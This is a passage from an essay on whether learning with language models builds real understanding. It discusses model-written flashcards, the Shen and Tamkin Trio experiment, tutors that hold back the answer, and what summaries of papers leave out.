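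The deck can still be useful, and the derivation on the batch-size card is worth learning. But a mistake on a flashcard is harder to forget than one in an article, because spaced repetition would have the reader rehearse it five times in five months. Before adding a card like this one, it makes sense to redo the calculation, change one quantity to see whether the result moves in the right direction, and look up any outside figure in its original source.

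### Who should write the cards

Those checks take most of the effort that having a model write the card was supposed to save. Some people think learners should make that effort anyway.

Matuschak's *Writing one's own spaced repetition prompts seems to promote understanding* cites as its main evidence a 2022 paper by Steven Pan and colleagues, which compared cards that learners made themselves with ready-made ones. Learners who made their own cards scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on questions about definitions and 0.29 higher on questions about applying the ideas. For definitions, the average learner who made the cards did better than about two-thirds of those who used ready-made ones. One likely reason is the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they have produced it themselves.

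Writing a card can also reveal a gap in understanding. The chicken stock recipe calls for low heat to get a cleaner flavour, and when Matuschak tried to write a card about this, he noticed that he didn't know why low heat has that effect, or quite what "cleaner" means. If Claude had written the card, it would probably have supplied a neat reason, and Matuschak might never have noticed the gap. This seems the best argument for Patel to write at least some cards himself, since he was slow to notice his own gap in reinforcement learning.

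The argument against writing flashcards by hand is mainly that it takes too much time. *Creating Flashcards with LLMs*, a post by someone who had used spaced repetition for 12 years, accepts that writing cards helps consolidate the material but doubts that it is an efficient way to strengthen memory. The writer automated the job and ran it on scientific papers and all of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a very long collection of essays. Few people would write cards for that much text by hand, so without a model they often wouldn't have any.

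Matuschak says beginners also find it hard to write good cards because they can't yet tell which details matter. A model trained on a lot of genetics probably can, which is what Patel valued in 2024. Experts can too. Matuschak and Michael Nielsen wrote the cards for *Quantum Country*, their online introduction to quantum computing, although Nielsen had earlier advised people to make their own. Early feedback suggested that the ready-made cards worked adequately, perhaps because they were better than most readers could have written.

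That defence depends on the cards being good. In 2026 Matuschak and Ozzie Kirkby, working as Memory Machines, tested whether models could turn a reader's highlights into cards that would still work after months of review, and whether they could tell good cards from bad. The models reliably rejected cards about the wrong thing. They were much worse at spotting cards that look fine but will fail later, for instance because the question has several valid answers. No model got more than 70% right when sorting usable cards from subtly broken ones. Even when shown the best card alongside three weaker ones, models picked a broken one about a third of the time. Newer models weren't better, and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the much older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

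This result calls for caution because Matuschak and Kirkby did most of the grading themselves, had no independent human to compare with the models, and nobody spent months reviewing the cards to see which ones failed in practice. A model might also have scored badly partly because its cards took a different angle on a highlight than the one Matuschak had in mind. Patel could tell the model which angle he wanted.

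The finding is still a concern for Patel's pipeline, because the critic has to do what the models in the test did badly. It should catch a card about the wrong topic, but Patel would reject that at a glance anyway. It is less likely to catch an ambiguous question, and the test didn't measure whether models notice factual errors such as the wrong number of experts. Matuschak (2024), in *A primitive for enabling environments*, suspects that the flashcard itself is part of the problem. A spaced-repetition program stores cards, but not the idea behind them or how that idea connects to whatever else the learner is thinking about. That is fine for learning a country's capital, but for something like batch size he wants a new system built around a different basic unit.

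Until one exists, Patel could reasonably have Claude write the cards on terms and basic facts, where a bad card is easy to spot and delete. He would do better to write his own cards on whatever confused him, once he understands it, and there should be only a few of those a week.

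## Whether this produces real understanding

Patel can write a good card about something that confused him only once he understands it, and he may think he understands it before he does. Following every step of a clear explanation feels like understanding, but the reader may discover only later that they can't derive the result alone, apply it to a new case or notice where it fails. Well-written textbooks could produce this kind of shallow understanding long before language models existed.

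A model answers every question as soon as the reader asks it, so the reader may never have to work anything out. If skill comes from working things out, someone could read excellent explanations for a week and be no more capable afterward. The historian Benjamin Breen, whom Willison (2025) quotes, worries that models are making effort "an optional factor" in higher education when it used to be the whole point.

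Patel's own accounts give some reason for doubt. He read about reinforcement learning for days before he noticed a basic gap in his understanding, and he calls it "kind of tragic" how little he now knows about subjects he once read deeply for the podcast. Language models aren't clearly to blame for either. A model's explanations may have hidden the gap or helped expose it, and people also forget what they read in books. His admissions are better evidence that a capable, motivated reader can spend days on a subject and miss something basic, with or without a model. He may also have other gaps that he hasn't noticed and so couldn't report.

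### How much an interviewer needs to know

Patel only has to ask good questions about a field, which takes less knowledge than working in it. He has written that the podcast trained him not to make assertions. He invites the guest to make a point, then pushes back or asks for clarification.

This protects Patel from many of the consequences of shallow understanding. When he asked David Reich why population replacement shouldn't count as natural selection, he had missed a statistical point, which Reich explained in a few minutes. A geneticist with the same misunderstanding might have designed the wrong test and spent months on it.

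Still, an interviewer who wants to push back has to notice during the conversation, without a model's help, where an answer fails. Patel understood Sutton's position well only after their interview, and in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) he partly credits his listeners' responses for that. He knew enough to ask good opening questions, but he presumably missed some follow-ups that he could have asked a week later.

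### Programmers who learned with a chatbot

Nobody has run an experiment on podcast preparation. The closest is probably *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 regular Python users to learn Trio, a library none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programs, which work on one task while another waits. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in an Anthropic fellowship.

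Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, with written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The chatbot users scored about 50% and the others about 65%, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The average chatbot user therefore did worse than roughly three-quarters of the others. The chatbot users weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

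The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the chatbot had run into a median of three errors while programming, compared with one for chatbot users. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio handles a function that has to wait, and were hard to fix without learning how that works. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI probably learned more because they resolved such errors themselves.

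They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users by how they had used it.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
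| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

Patel's "Why is that?" most resembles the questions of the seven people who asked only about concepts, and they scored about as well as the people with no chatbot. This is encouraging for him, but the groups are tiny and the participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The twelve people in the three high-scoring groups averaged 69%, slightly above the group without AI, but this comparison leaves out the lower-scoring AI users while including everyone in the group without AI. A proper test would randomly assign some people to ask only about concepts.

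Like Patel, the participants were adults who needed to learn something technical quickly. But their incentives were different, because Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Patel has no program to hand in, so he has less reason to let a model do the work. The quiz also came right after the programming, so it doesn't show how much either group would have remembered in an interview two weeks later.

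### Tutors that hold back the answer

The advice attributed to Patel in *The Best Prompts To Get The Most Out Of AI* includes telling a model "Don't tell me the answer." Experiments with students suggest that instructions like this can prevent harm, but it's less clear that they help.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. In four 90-minute sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI.

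KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test they took alone. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, and did about as well as them on the test.

So the tutor removed the harm, but the large improvement in practice didn't carry over to the test. A student or teacher who looked only at the practice sessions would have thought the tutor was working very well. This test result isn't unusual. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, AI repeatedly improves performance on the task while leaving later unassisted ability flat or lower, though much depends on how the learner and the AI interact.

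These students were teenagers working through problems a teacher had set, and many probably just wanted to finish. Patel chooses his own questions and wants to know the answers. The hint-giving tutor is fairly close to his Socratic instruction, but the test measured whether students could solve school problems, which he doesn't need to do in an interview.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Greg Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from Harvard, where 194 undergraduates studied two physics topics. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and the other in a class where students solved problems together with instructors' help. The median improvement in test scores from before the lesson to after it was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically spent 49 minutes on the tutored lesson, compared with an hour in class.

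These learners are closer to Patel, since they were able adults meeting a topic for the first time. But their instructors had planned the order of the questions and written step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions, so it didn't have to work out what mattered or whether an answer was right. Patel's tutor usually lacks this help. He could provide something similar for chip design by loading a textbook and its worked exercises, but not for Sutskever's unpublished research. The study also compared the tutor with a class that moves at one pace for everybody, so some of the benefit may have come from letting students go at their own speed, which a book does too.

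Some workers have kept what they learned from AI after losing access to it. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. When the software went down, agents who had used it still handled problems faster than before they got it. They had presumably absorbed good replies by using them repeatedly, whereas Patel usually moves on to another subject after a week or two.

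### Whether learners can tell

Patel believes that this way of studying works for him, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In the Turkish trial, students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, even the high achievers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, reviewed in *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), experienced programmers working on software they knew well were about 19% slower with AI but believed they had been faster. AI tools are much better now, so the slowdown may have gone, but that wouldn't make people better judges of their own work.

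Other learners did notice a loss. The chatbot users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment rated their own learning lower than the other group, and some said afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior software developers interviewed thought learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading, research and trial and error, though one of them also praised AI as "a tutor that's there for you". Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported reading documentation less often when they worked with AI.

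The difference may be that Shen and Tamkin's participants had just taken a hard quiz, and the developers needed their code to work for their jobs. It's harder to stay overconfident after failing at something. Patel spends most of the week either reading or talking to models, and neither will show him that he is wrong unless he tries to find out.

### Implementing, writing and explaining

Patel's best check on his understanding is to implement a key idea from scratch. He considers this the most valuable way to turn what he reads into a view of his own, because it forces him to understand the parts of an algorithm and how they fit together. Shen and Tamkin's results support him, since a program can fail in ways that make its author rethink the idea.

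Suppose Patel implements the simplest RL algorithm, which should make rewarded actions more likely. Standard machine-learning libraries minimise the quantity they are given, so he has to put a minus sign in front of a quantity he wants to increase. If he forgets it, the program runs without an error message but makes rewarded actions less likely. To find the mistake himself, he would have to think through what each update does to the actions' probabilities.

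He could also paste the code into Claude and ask what was wrong. Claude would find the missing sign in seconds, but he might learn only that a sign was missing. The four participants who repeatedly asked the chatbot to check their code had the lowest average score of any group. Retyping a model's code wouldn't help much either, because participants who typed in the chatbot's code did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. How well Patel's implementations test his understanding depends on how much help he gets with them, which he doesn't say.

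For the many subjects that don't allow this, Patel makes do with what he calls "lossier mechanisms", such as blog posts and spreadsheet models. A spreadsheet about orbital data centers is a weaker check than a program that plays a game, because it produces a number whether or not the radiator formula is right. He could test the formula on an existing satellite whose power and radiator area are public.

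Writing a "hot take" makes Patel connect pieces of evidence he has only met separately. How many of his mistakes this exposes depends on who hears it. A friend from outside the field can point out a step that makes no sense, but only someone who knows the field can spot one that is plausible but false. Patel's follow-up on Sutton went to everyone who had listened to the interview, and he apologised in advance to Sutton for any remaining errors. Sending a draft to one of Sutton's colleagues before the interview would have been even more useful.

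Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives similar advice to people entering AI research in *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025). (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network.) He recommends using language models heavily, and suggests explaining a paper back to the model in one's own words and asking for criticism, with a prompt that discourages flattery. The model can then partly stand in for Patel's friend, and is available at any hour.

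Nanda tells beginners to spend no more than about a month on the basics and then start small research projects, because people learn research only by doing it. Patel's preparation ends at roughly the point where those projects begin. In the AMA, Patel asked whether a beginner could still get noticed by solving an open problem in a public software project, as researchers had a few years earlier. Sholto Douglas replied that Anthropic still looks for this when hiring, a standard that asking good questions about someone else's solution would not meet.

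A researcher also has to interpret ambiguous results. If a modified RL algorithm scores higher than the original, the modification may be better, the researcher may have spent longer tuning it, or the higher score may be due to luck, since RL results can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random starting point. The researcher has to decide how many runs to do and how to tune both versions fairly, and then accept that the improvement may disappear. Patel only has to ask "How do you know it wasn't luck?" and recognise a poor answer. He could learn that question from a model in a minute, but learning to choose the right experiment takes practice with experiments that went wrong.

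Discussing podcasting in the AMA, Patel said he doubts that people improve much by repeating something without a "reward signal", meaning feedback on how well they did. Researchers get that signal from experiments, sometimes several times a day. Patel's strongest signal of how well he understands a subject is the guest's reaction, which comes after he has finished preparing.

### What a summary leaves out

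Patel said that papers are rarely better than a model's summary, though the remark is known only from an automated extract. This is quite plausible for a paper's main concept, because researchers write for specialists and have to satisfy reviewers, while a model can write for whoever is asking.

Shen and Tamkin's paper is a good test case because its main finding can be stated in two sentences. People who learned a new software library with a chatbot understood it less well afterwards. But those who used the chatbot to improve their understanding did fine. Someone preparing to interview Shen or Tamkin could write several decent questions from that summary.

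A researcher would need to know that "those who used the chatbot to improve their understanding" were twelve people, and that the 86% is the average of only two people's scores. Shen and Tamkin also report the headline gap, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, as 17%, but 4.15 / 27 is 15.4%. The text of Anthropic's own summary gives the averages as 50% and 67%, but the chart beside it shows about 50% and 65%, which fits the smaller gap. The error doesn't change the conclusion, but a summary would probably repeat the 17%.

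The failed pilots would be even more useful to someone planning a similar experiment. In the first, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, Shen and Tamkin warned participants more strictly, and about a quarter still did. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. A summary of the findings wouldn't need to include this, but anyone who repeated the experiment without knowing about the pilots could easily end up comparing AI users with other AI users.

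A model can supply all of these details if the reader asks how many people were in each group or what went wrong in the pilots. But the reader has to know to ask, and people mostly learn that by reading methods sections. Asking the model to judge the evidence is less reliable. Dan McKinley gave a model a paper, a passage from a book that cited it, and the claim the citation was meant to support, then asked whether the paper supported the claim. He found his first results disappointing, though this was one reader's informal test and a current model might do better.

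Summaries may also leave people with less to say. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People learned about an everyday topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a model's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used the model wrote sparser and less original advice, and readers were less likely to adopt it. This held even when both groups had seen the same core facts. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to people who follow links having to find and combine the information themselves.

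Their participants cared much less about gardening than Patel does about his guests' work, and he questions a model for hours instead of reading one reply. But the experiments measured how well people wrote advice for someone else, which is close to explaining a "hot take" to a friend, a skill he wants to have. For background papers, he can reasonably stop at the summary. For the paper central to an interview, he would do better to read the methods and results himself and write down what he thinks is wrong with them before asking the model.
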